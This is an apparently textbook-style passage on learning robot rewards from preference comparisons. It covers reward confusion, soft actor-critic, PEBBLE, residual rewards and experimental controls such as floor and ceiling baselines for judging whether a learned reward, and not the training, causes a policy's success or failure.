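A learned reward may fail to train a good policy when it depends on a feature that is hard to construct from the network's inputs. In Itch Scratching, the tool has to touch the right spot, move far enough from its previous point of contact and not press too hard. The reward network received all the numbers needed to check these conditions, including those from the previous step. Tien and colleagues gave it more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors, but the policy still did not learn to scratch. When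 they added a single input, "scratched", that indicated whether all the conditions held, performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory more readily than a rule that combines many inputs and applies only at certain moments. This remedy is of limited use, because a designer who can program the "scratched" input has already written the hardest part of the reward.

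### Close to the true reward on one dataset, far from it on another

Like accuracy, EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues proposed, depends on the data used to compute it. Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure how far a learned reward was from the true one, once on the preference data and once on the states and actions from policy training.

| Learned reward | Distance on preference data | Distance on policy data |
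|---|---|---|
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Large network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Small network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Feeding, food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

On the preference data, the reward fitted to noisy labels looks better than the one fitted to clean labels, and the large network looks better than the small one, but both rankings reverse on the policy's data. A researcher who used the preference data to choose between these rewards would have chosen wrongly both times, even if they could compare each one with the true reward.

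The strength of this evidence varies. The effect is clear for the networks of different sizes, where distances roughly triple from one dataset to the other. The differences due to label noise are small, and the reward fitted to clean labels even came closer to the true reward on the policy's data. Hiding the food produced a reward so bad that the preference data alone revealed it.

### How far the result carries

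All labels came from the true reward, so human mistakes cannot explain the failures in the main table. But this setup doesn't show how often comparisons made by real people would lead to the same outcome. People would make more errors, and they may also judge by things the true reward leaves out.

Each average covers only three seeds and doesn't show how much individual runs differed. This hardly matters in Itch Scratching, where an average of 1.3% means that no seed exceeded about 4%. In Reacher, no seed can have exceeded 30%. The 60% average in Feeding is harder to interpret, because it could come from three mediocre policies or from two good ones and a useless one.

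The trajectories also came only from an expert with added noise, except in Reacher, where Tien and colleagues also tried trajectories from partly trained policies and got no better results. They tuned the fitting procedure only roughly and only on the medium dataset, so better settings might have fixed some of the rewards.

The most important limit is that, in the main experiments, the judge had finished before the policy began to train, so nobody compared a spinning arm with a reaching one. In the usual procedure, the judge would soon have seen the arm spin. Christiano and colleagues concluded from their endless Pong rallies that judges should give feedback throughout training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found that policies persistently exploited the learned reward only when the feedback was frozen.

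Tien and colleagues tested this remedy in an appendix. They started with a reward and a policy trained as before. They then took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included at least one new trajectory, and added these pairs to the data. They trained the reward for 10 more epochs and the policy for 100 more iterations, and repeated this cycle 50 times. The reward's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

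This conflicts with the Atari result, and neither experiment explains the difference. One possible explanation is that each round adjusted a reward network that already favoured the wrong behaviour and a policy that already exhibited it, rather than training either from scratch. The first round would also have added only 3,285 pairs to the 52,326 in the largest dataset. The appendix therefore shows that this form of repeated querying can fail, but it is weaker evidence about systems such as PEBBLE, in which the judge compares the policy's behaviour from early on.

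### Later work on reward confusion

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds to produce the problem. In three of them, the agent has to walk to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In good trajectories the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, so still water predicts success. But an agent can get still water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal usually has the same position or colour in the training data but varies in the test. Chen and colleagues limited low-return trajectories to 10% of the data, reasoning that failures are expensive to collect in practice.

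With 300 random comparisons, results depended heavily on the seed. On one task, where the agent must cross a row of lava, the average return over five seeds was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute such spreads to the share of runs in which the learned reward encodes the wrong goal. In a separate test with 25 seeds, 6 runs of the standard method failed. At that rate, an experiment with three seeds would have a 44% chance of showing no failures.

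Their own method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It estimates which new trajectory would reveal most about the network's weights and asks the judge for enough comparisons to place it in the list. Its relation to every other trajectory follows from the ranking, so if A beats B and B beats C, the judge doesn't have to compare A with C. For the same number of questions, IMPEC had the higher average return on five of the six tasks, by a visible margin in most of them, and all methods did badly on the sixth. It failed in 2 of 25 runs instead of 6, but this difference could be luck (p = 0.08). Two older methods that also choose informative questions, but one pair at a time, were often indistinguishable from random selection.

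Adding more random comparisons also worked eventually in the grid world. With 900, some runs of the standard method still failed, and the spread between seeds shrank to IMPEC's level only at 1,500. Reacher did not improve in this way. A likely reason is that the grid-world data contained some trajectories in which the agent stopped in the wrong place, so a larger sample included more comparisons that separate still water from the goal. In Reacher, more comparisons between slow arms would not show how the judge rates a fast spin.

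The same confusion can arise from images. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, fitted rewards for the Atari game Beam Rider as small decision trees, which a person can inspect. One tree assigned a high reward to states in which the player was about to hit an enemy and zero to states in which the enemy had just exploded. Both the explosion and the loss of a life cause a yellow flash. Policies trained on such rewards moved to one edge of the screen, avoided being hit and never fired.

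Evidence from real robots supports the emphasis on coverage. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) started with a general reward model that scores a robot's progress from video. In a cup-stacking task that began with some cups already stacked, the model scored the task as about half complete before the arm had moved any cup. Training on this reward cut the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples of failure from four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the policy's own attempts, videos of people and a simulation. Across three tasks, average success was 40% with the original reward and between 60% and 73% with the fine-tuned ones. A person also labelled each training episode as a success or failure, so the learned reward was not the only training signal.

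Adding more failures did not always improve the reward. With ten of the policy's own attempts per task, the reward ordered test trajectories better than the original model did, but with twenty it ordered them worse than with none. Training time grew with the amount of data, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues could not separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

Other researchers try to get more information from each comparison. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason, such as "avoids collisions", and fit the reward so that the feature named in the reason accounts for the preference. They test this on cubes whose colours are swapped after training. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, ask about features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear and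 tell the person which features to pay attention to. In a user study, both changes brought the learned reward closer to the intended one, and each worked better when combined with the other.

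## Training a policy on the learned reward with soft actor-critic

Tien and colleagues discovered the spinning arm only because they trained a policy on the learned reward. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which is also the basis of PEBBLE and many later methods. The policy SAC produces depends on properties of the reward that preference accuracy doesn't measure, especially the reward's scale.

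### One run from start to finish

To the usual expected return, SAC adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices. In slightly simplified form, the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) present in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\hat r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

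where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy and the *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. At a temperature of zero, only the reward matters. A higher temperature keeps the agent trying different actions, which helps it find better ones.

SAC trains two kinds of network. The *actor*, which is the policy, takes a state and outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each part of the action, and the program draws the action from these curves. The *critic*, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total reward and entropy bonus that follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. In the drawer task, a good critic gives a high value to closing the gripper on the handle, even though the drawer has not moved yet.

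A run starts by collecting experience. The actor supplies an action, the simulator returns the next state $s'$, and the learned reward scores the step. The program stores all of this in the *replay buffer*, a large record of past experience.

The program then draws a random batch of stored steps and adjusts the critic to reduce the *soft Bellman residual*:

$$J_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],\qquad y=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\big(\bar Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big).$$

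Here $a'$ is a new action drawn from the current policy in state $s'$. Suppose the learned reward is 0.4, the estimated value of the next action is 20, the temperature is 0.1 and $\log\pi$ is −1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target $y$ is 0.4 + 0.99 × 20.1 ≈ 20.3. If the critic's current estimate is 18, the update raises it. The reward network directly contributes 0.4 of the target, and nearly all the rest is the critic's estimate for the next step. Over many updates, an error in the reward therefore spreads from the state where it occurs to the states that lead there.

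The bar over $Q$ marks the *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. Without it, every update to the critic would immediately change its own target. PEBBLE moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each target update, so halving a gap between them takes about 140 of these updates.

SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. The actor update favours actions with high estimates, including overestimates, and taking the minimum reduces this bias. Haarnoja and colleagues found that one critic was enough to learn even a difficult humanoid task, but two made training much faster. The second critic does not protect against errors in the learned reward, because both critics are trained on that reward.

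The next step updates the actor by reducing

$$J_\pi(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)-Q_\theta(s,a)\big].$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first term as a penalty for becoming too certain. The second term pulls the actor towards actions with high estimated value. The program computes how $Q$ would change if the action changed slightly, then shifts the actor's output in the direction that increases $Q$. This calculation doesn't use the reward network, so the network's errors affect the actor only through the critic.

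The program then collects more experience and repeats the updates, often hundreds of thousands of times. To test the finished policy, Haarnoja and colleagues used the centre of each bell curve instead of a random draw.

### Why the scale of the reward matters

Multiplying a learned reward by 0.1 does not change which segment has the higher total or which policy has the highest expected return, so the reward's preference accuracy stays the same. But SAC maximizes entropy as well as reward, so the smaller reward gives entropy more relative weight unless the entropy coefficient is scaled down too.

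If the actor could represent any distribution, the best policy for a given critic would choose each action with a probability proportional to

$$e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Suppose the agent makes a single choice between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, at a temperature of 0.2. The odds in favour of the better action are $e^{1/0.2}=e^5\approx148$, so the policy picks it 99% of the time. Dividing both rewards by ten lowers the odds to $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, and the policy then picks the better action 62% of the time.

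*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, found that the policy stayed close to random when the rewards were too small, and became nearly deterministic and explored too little when they were too large.

The preference loss depends on the reward's scale, but minimizing it doesn't necessarily give a scale that suits SAC. Suppose a judge prefers segment A to segment B 95% of the time. The loss is lowest when A's total reward exceeds B's by $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$. If A is equally better at every step, the difference per step is 0.29 for 10-step segments but only 0.06 for 50-step segments. Two teams using these segment lengths could ask the same judge about the same behaviours, reach the same accuracy and end up with rewards that differ fivefold in scale.

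The problem is worse when the labels contain no errors. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the judge always prefers A, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows. The final scale of the reward then depends on when training stops and on any limits built into the network. The paper softens the labels so that the lead that minimizes the loss is finite.

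A researcher can control the scale of the learned reward by dividing it by its standard deviation on a fixed set of steps. When comparing two rewards, the researcher should use the same steps for both and keep each divisor constant during training. A running estimate of the standard deviation would change as the policy improves, so the same behaviour would earn different rewards at different times. Two rewards with equal standard deviations can still affect the policy differently, for example if one varies mostly with the starting position, which the agent cannot influence, and the other varies mostly with the agent's actions.

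PEBBLE instead passes the output of each reward network through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return cannot exceed 100. This limits how much the network can overrate behaviour absent from its training data, but doesn't ensure that it ranks that behaviour correctly. For example, the arm will still spin if spinning earns 0.9 per step and reaching the target earns 0.6.

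The third approach adjusts the temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues set a target $\bar{\mathcal H}$ for the policy's average entropy and update $\alpha$ to reduce

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\alpha\bar{\mathcal H}\big].$$

The temperature rises when the policy's entropy is below the target and falls when the entropy is above it. In the example with two actions, a policy that picks the better one 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.04. If that were the target and the rewards shrank tenfold, the temperature would eventually fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the policy would again pick the better action 99% of the time.

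The target applies to the average over all states, so the policy can be precise where the choice of action matters and more random elsewhere. Haarnoja and colleagues found that automatic tuning worked well on all their simulated benchmarks and largely removed the need to tune the temperature for each task. But the adjustment takes time, and a poor starting temperature still affects the early experience, which remains in the buffer. So automatic tuning reduces the effect of reward scale on a comparison but may not remove it.

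### PEBBLE

In the run described above, the reward is finished before policy training starts. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues train the reward and the policy together, and many later methods follow their approach.

For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE has the agent explore without any labels, because a new policy moves at random and a judge learns little from comparing two clips of an arm twitching. During this phase, it rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the buffer.

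The judge then answers a batch of questions at regular intervals. To choose them, the program draws many random pairs of segments and keeps those with the most uncertain predicted preferences. These can be pairs for which several reward networks make different predictions, or pairs with a predicted preference close to 50%. These methods did about as well as choosing pairs at random on the easier Meta-World tasks, such as closing a drawer, and generally did better on the harder ones.

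To make reward learning more stable, PEBBLE fits a group of three reward networks, called an *ensemble*, to the answers.

After each update of the reward function, PEBBLE *relabels* the replay buffer by recomputing the reward of every step. Without relabelling, the buffer might contain ten nearly identical steps, nine with a reward of 0.8 from an old version of the function and one with the new reward of −0.3. The critic minimises a squared error, so it would learn as if the reward were the average, 0.69, and the policy would keep seeking behaviour that the current reward function penalises. Since each of the critic's targets includes the estimate for the next step, the mistake would also spread to earlier states.

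When the learned reward changes, the rewards stored with old experience become outdated. Algorithms that discard their experience after every update mostly avoid this problem, which is why Christiano and colleagues chose them in 2017. SAC reuses old experience to save simulator time, but its stored rewards can be relabelled without new simulation because the buffer already contains the states and actions. The critic still needs some time to adapt, since its estimates reflect the previous reward.

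Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a four-legged walking robot, using 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploring before the first labels improved it further. They did not report the same test for robot arms.

On six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE matched the success rate of SAC trained on the true reward, judging by learning curves averaged over ten runs. The number of comparisons was large:

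| Tasks | Total comparisons tested | Comparisons per session | Steps between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 | 64 | 2,400 |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 and 50,000 | 128 | 4,800 |

A simulated teacher supplied all these labels without errors. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a person would take two to three and a half hours to label 2,500 comparisons and 42 to 69 hours to label 50,000. When Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, they taught simpler skills, such as a backflip, which took 50 comparisons, and spent at most an hour on each skill.

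The results show that the whole procedure can work, but they are less informative about the final reward because the policy learned from a series of rewards. The last reward alone may not be able to train a new policy from scratch.

### Adding a learned correction to a rough reward

A designer often knows something about the task even if they cannot write a complete reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep this rough reward $r^0$, which they call the prior, and use comparisons to learn a correction $r'$:

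$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The method was tried with three kinds of prior: a simple formula that penalised the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal, a reward function written by the language model GPT-5, and a reward learned from 50 demonstrations. The rest of the method is PEBBLE without the initial exploration.

The correction lies between −1 and 1, so it is too small to fix a prior that varies by hundreds of points. Cao and colleagues therefore rescale priors with a large spread.

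The largest gains came with unreliable judges. The table gives success rates for pressing a button in Meta-World:

| Reward used for training | Judge errs mainly on close pairs | 10% of labels flipped | 15% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Comparisons only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With distance formula | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With GPT-5 reward | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
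| With reward from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The first column of results comes from methods based on PEBBLE after 300,000 steps. The other two come from methods based on MRN, a different way of learning from preferences, after 500,000 steps. Results can therefore be compared within a column, but not between the first column and the others.

The prior also helped when comparisons were scarce. With five questions per session instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with the distance formula or the GPT-5 reward stayed at 85% or more. But the prior was not enough by itself. On two tasks, SAC trained only on a prior reached at most 60%, and adding the learned correction raised this to 100%.

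Cao and colleagues also tried a prior with the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for staying away from the button. The learned correction canceled the prior, and the combined reward reached nearly 100% preference accuracy within 50,000 steps. The policy eventually pressed the button every time. On a second task, unlocking a door, learning with the reversed prior was slower than PEBBLE was without a prior.

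They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. The hardest task was to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal. After 800,000 simulated steps, the policy trained with a prior succeeded in 95% of attempts, while PEBBLE's policy succeeded in none. On a pushing task, their success rates were 95% and 90%, respectively. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 20 attempts per run.

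These success rates measure the prior and the correction together. A researcher testing which of two sets of comparisons is better has to use the same prior for both. They should also check what the prior contains, because one variant in Cao and colleagues' tests gave the agent a point whenever it met the task's success condition. With a prior like that, a high success rate is little evidence of what the comparisons contributed.

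The policy can influence the reward more directly. In *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), a model that processes images and text compares pictures of the final scene, each with the robot's path drawn on it. Drawing the paths raised the model's labelling accuracy by about 15–20% on Meta-World tasks. SAC trains the policy, and the program relabels the buffer after each reward update. Singh and colleagues report success rates of around 70–80%, compared with below 50% for standard approaches. But they also add a term to the reward's loss that favours high learned returns for the current policy. On its own, this term raises the score of whatever the policy already does, good or bad, so the success rate doesn't depend only on the quality of the labels.

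### Other ways to train the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Tien and colleagues used for two of their tasks, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how far the policy can move in one update. It does not reuse old experience, so stale rewards are much less of a problem. PPO can also run without an entropy bonus, as in *B-Pref*, and then multiplying the reward by 0.1 does not change which policy is best.

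PPO's disadvantage is that it needs more experience. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE and a PPO-based method the same initial exploration and the same way of choosing questions. PEBBLE did better in most environments, with especially large gains on the two robot-arm tasks. A poor result with PPO may therefore be due more to the algorithm than to the reward. The comparison does not isolate the algorithm's effect, because each method learned its own reward during training.

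In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts in the simulator during training. The researcher scores every recorded step with the learned reward, then runs an algorithm such as implicit Q-learning or TD3+BC, both of which Bai and colleagues use as baselines. These algorithms are designed to avoid actions that the data do not support.

In offline training, the reward has to be right only about behaviour in or near the dataset, so the test is weaker. A policy trained on slow arm movements would be unlikely to discover a fast spin, so a reward that overrates spinning could pass. A poor result is also hard to interpret, because the dataset may contain too little good behaviour.

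In 2026, robotics researchers often fine-tune a policy already trained on demonstrations. It may be a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands, or a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them into actions over several steps. SAC's actor update uses the probability of an action, which is difficult to compute for a diffusion policy, so the update does not apply directly. One simple alternative is to train the policy to imitate its own attempts that score highest under the learned reward.

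Since the policy can already do part of the task, the reward has to distinguish between attempts that look similar, such as a firm grasp and one that is about to slip, rather than guide the policy from random movement to success. The success rate after training is meaningful only when compared with the original policy's. In Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' cup-stacking task, for example, training on a flawed reward made the original policy much worse.

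| Method | Source of experience | Where the reward has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Current and earlier policies | On everything the agent tries, from its first movements to the finished task |
| PPO | Current policy | On the same range of behaviour, one stage at a time |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Fixed dataset | On behaviour in or near the dataset |
| Fine-tuning | Pretrained policy and its later versions | On small differences between fairly competent attempts |

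SAC and PPO are the more demanding tests because the agent can reach behaviour that nobody recorded. For a robot that will only run a lightly fine-tuned policy, the last test may be closer to the intended use.

### A checklist for comparing two rewards

A fair comparison changes the reward and nothing else. The values below are those that PEBBLE uses on Meta-World.

- Freeze both rewards and train a fresh policy on each, starting with an empty replay buffer.
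- Report the inputs to the reward network, any limit on its output, how the ensemble's scores are combined, and the data used for normalisation.
- Report whether the temperature is fixed or automatic, its starting value (0.1) and the target entropy.
- Use the same actor and critic for both rewards. This includes the network size (256 units per layer), learning rate (0.0003), batch size (512), discount factor (0.99) and speed of the target network (0.005, every second update).
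- Fix the episode length and state whether an episode can end early, since a constant added to the reward then matters.
- Give the number of labels, the length of the segments, the judge's error rate and the method of choosing pairs. If these differ, the comparison is between two labelling procedures as well as two rewards.
- Set the number of simulator steps and updates per step in advance. In one of their summary plots, Cao and colleagues compared methods at the first step where one of them had reached 100% success in eight of ten runs, which favours fast learners.
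- Tune the settings once, on the true reward if there is one. Tuning them separately for each reward can favour whichever reward gets more attention.
- Train a policy on the true reward with the same settings, and use the same success condition and number of seeds for every run.
- Publish the configuration files. Cao and colleagues' main text gives the learning rate of the reward network as 0.003, but their appendix gives 0.0003 for the same kind of task.

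## Controls that separate a bad reward from bad training

The main objection to judging a reward by its policy is that the result also depends on how well the training worked, as Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. A good reward can look bad because the learner was unstable, its settings were poor or the random seed was unlucky. The test also takes a lot of compute.

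If a policy opens the drawer in only 10% of test episodes, the cause could be the reward or the training. Four controls can help narrow it down: training the same learner on the true reward, training it on uninformative rewards, training a fresh policy on the frozen learned reward, and using the learned reward to score a policy that already does the task well.

### Training on the true reward

For this control, the researcher replaces the learned reward with the true one and changes nothing else. The resulting success rate is the *ceiling*, roughly what this learner can achieve with a correct reward.

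If a learner does poorly even with the true reward, its failure with a learned reward is weak evidence against the learned reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained several offline learners on 15 Meta-World tasks. On a task that involved picking an object out of a bin, conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline algorithm, had a 0% success rate with the true reward. Behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and imitates the recorded actions, succeeded 72% of the time. The data therefore contained enough information to do the task, but CQL failed to use it, so a 0% success rate for CQL with a learned reward would be no evidence against that reward.

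A policy trained on a learned reward can also outperform one trained on the true reward, as Christiano and colleagues found. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained policies to press a button from above with a wall in the way. The success rate was 56% with the true reward and 79% with a reward learned from 500 comparisons.

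Outside simulation, a human operator's success rate is a rough substitute for the ceiling, but it shows only that the robot can physically do the task.

### Training on useless rewards

The *floor* is the success rate that the learner reaches without any useful information from the reward. There are three common ways to measure it:

- *Zero.* Every step earns 0, so the result depends only on the learner, the data and the task.
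- *Random.* Every recorded step gets a random number between 0 and 1. These numbers mostly average out, so the result should be close to the one for zero.
- *Negated.* Every step earns the true reward with its sign reversed. If the policy still succeeds, the reward has little influence on what the learner does.

With SAC, the floor is low on most manipulation tasks. When the reward is zero, SAC has only its entropy bonus to maximise, so the arm moves almost at random. In offline learning, the floor can be surprisingly high.

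Li and colleagues showed this with about 16,000 training runs. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, and a score of 100 is roughly expert level. An offline learner called ATAC, trained on a dataset of mediocre hopping, scored 85 with the true reward, 94 with a reward of zero, 92 with random rewards and 91.5 with the true reward negated. The recorded behaviour averaged 44, so the learner had not just copied its data.

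Offline learners can produce a good policy from a bad reward because they are pessimistic about actions that the data do not support. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising the reward it receives among only those policies that stay within the recorded behaviour over the long run. They call this the survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the data is a good one, any reward will produce a good policy.

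In the hopping data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings show the best hopping. Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the robot fell before training on the wrong rewards. Falling then takes a policy outside the data, which a pessimistic learner avoids even if the negated reward favours falling. Because this changed the data as well as the reward, they also trained with the true reward on the data without those steps. ATAC's score barely changed, from 85 to 88.

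The effect disappears when the data contain many ways to survive. In HalfCheetah, a running task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps no matter how badly the agent runs. On a dataset that mixed mediocre and expert running, ATAC scored 92 with the true reward and 41 to 46 with the wrong ones.

Two of the Meta-World tasks that Li and colleagues used also appear in the work of Choi and colleagues, and both groups trained policies with implicit Q-learning. The results were very different:

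| Task | Data | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Li and colleagues | 93% | 84% | 52% |
| Open a drawer | Choi and colleagues | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| Close a box | Li and colleagues | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Close a box | Choi and colleagues | 93% | 1% | 0% |

If a policy trained with a learned reward opened the drawer 85% of the time, that would be almost no evidence that the reward works if the policy was trained on the data in the first row, but good evidence if it was trained on the data in the second.

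The first group's data came from a scripted policy that can do the task. Each dataset had 10 clean trajectories and 100 with added noise. Li and colleagues ended every episode as soon as the task succeeded and marked the last state as final, which a learner treats as a state it can stay in forever. They note that without this change all episodes would last 500 steps and the data would generally not favour success in this way. They also tuned the learner's settings separately for each reward, which may have raised the results for wrong rewards.

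Choi and colleagues built their datasets to avoid a high floor. For eight tasks, they trained SAC on the true reward with three seeds, saved everything in the replay buffers and stopped when the success rate was near 50%. The data include clumsy early attempts as well as successes, so a policy can stay within the data without doing the task. They then trained on all three useless rewards to check that the reward made a difference.

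Li and colleagues suggest summarising the floor in one number,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}})},$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on the three useless rewards. The number is 1 if the worst of these policies earns nothing and infinite if it does as well as the best policy. For the hopping data it is about 12. With success rates in place of returns, it is about 2.1 for the first drawer dataset and 1 for the second. Because the formula uses the minimum, a poor result with the negated reward can hide a high one with zero. A value of 2.1 looks modest, but the policy trained on zero opened the drawer 84% of the time. It is better to report the three results separately.

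### A learned reward between the floor and the ceiling

Choi and colleagues used their datasets to compare ways of learning a reward from 500 comparisons. The standard method fits a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs of segments. Their own method, LiRE, builds a ranked list of segments, much as Chen and colleagues' IMPEC does with trajectories. LiRE also changes the Bradley–Terry formula, using each segment's total predicted reward in place of its exponential. The probability of preferring A to B is then $\hat R_A/(\hat R_A+\hat R_B)$, where all totals are positive.

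| Task | Zero reward | Standard method | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 26% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 25% | 25% | 49% | 79% |
| Turn a dial | 16% | 50% | 79% | 75% |
| Press a button from above | 12% | 10% | 67% | 88% |
| Close a box | 1% | 10% | 52% | 93% |
| Press a button, with a wall | 2% | 0% | 79% | 56% |

Each figure is an average over six seeds. The standard method's learned reward added nothing on the sweeping task, while on the box task it closed about a tenth of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without the floor, the sweeping result would look better, at 25% against 10%. With LiRE, the policy closed 45% of the gap on the sweeping task.

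Returns need the same correction. On a simulated humanoid walking task, LiRE's policy had an average return of 104, which is 41% of the 251 achieved by training on the true reward. But training on a reward of zero achieved 60, so the learned reward closed only 23% of the gap between the zero reward and the true reward.

The learner and the data were the same in every column and the ceilings were mostly high, so the standard method's failures were mainly due to its rewards. The comparisons may not have caused the poor rewards, because the original reward networks had not been trained for long enough. When Choi and colleagues trained the standard reward network for 5,000 passes through the comparisons instead of 300, success rose from 10% to 32% on the box task and from 0% to 25% on the button behind the wall.

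The form of the preference model also matters. If LiRE's model and the Bradley–Terry model both fit the data perfectly, LiRE's total reward for a segment is proportional to the exponential of the Bradley–Terry total. The two rewards then rank all segments in the same order and have the same preference accuracy, but LiRE's has much larger gaps among the best segments. Changing only the formula from Bradley–Terry to LiRE's, without using ranked lists, raised success from 25% to 50% on the sweeping task and from 10% to 37% on the button task without a wall.

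Choi and colleagues also tested their method, LiRE, with one of themselves as the judge, answering 200 questions for each method. The resulting policies succeeded at pressing the button 38% of the time with the standard method and 91% with LiRE. These policies learned from a new dataset that had not been checked with useless rewards, so it is unclear how much of the 38% came from the learned reward, though the difference between the methods is still informative.

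### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

In PEBBLE and similar methods, the policy is *co-trained*, meaning that it learns while the reward is still changing. The policy's success therefore does not show that the final reward alone could train a policy. To test this, the researcher freezes the final reward, trains a newly initialised policy on it and measures that policy's true return or success rate.

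*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gave half a page to a test of this kind and found that new policies could fail when trained on a learned reward, even if the policy originally trained alongside that reward had played well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues made this test the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023).

The experiment used HalfCheetah, with SAC as the learner and a simulated teacher that made errors according to the Bradley–Terry model. Every run had 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds. The settings differed only in how long the co-trained policy trained between rounds, which ranged from about 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round, or 1 million to 8 million over a whole run. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five fresh policies were trained on each reward.

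More practice raised the true return of the co-trained policies but lowered that of new policies. A researcher who looked only at the co-trained policies would have chosen the setting whose rewards were worst at training new ones.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mix of behaviour in the comparisons. With 160,000 steps between rounds, the policy soon runs well, and most of the segments being compared show good running. In a dataset from one of these training runs, the segments were concentrated at high true rewards, while a dataset from a training run with 1 million steps covered the whole range. A reward fitted mostly to good running may give poor guidance to a policy that still moves at random, but the co-trained policy is past the stage where it needs that guidance.

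This explanation fits the data but is still a hypothesis, because no experiment changed the mix of segments while keeping the amount of practice fixed. In a small grid world, more practice did not noticeably harm the fresh policies. The learned rewards there did move further from the true reward in EPIC distance, but fresh policies could still learn from them.

The design of ten rewards with five policies each is useful beyond this experiment. If all five policies fail on some rewards and succeed on others, the rewards probably differ in quality. If one or two policies fail on every reward, unreliable training is more likely. Because five policies share each reward, the 50 fresh policies are not 50 independent tests of the method. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher should resample the ten rewards, keeping each one's five policies together.

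A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues rules out bad training altogether. In a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms with a narrow gap between them, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The grid was small enough to calculate directly the best policy for a learned reward plus a small bonus for randomness, so any failure had to come from the learned reward.

With a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than their co-trained counterparts, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as its counterpart. The co-trained policies performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the problem with the single network.

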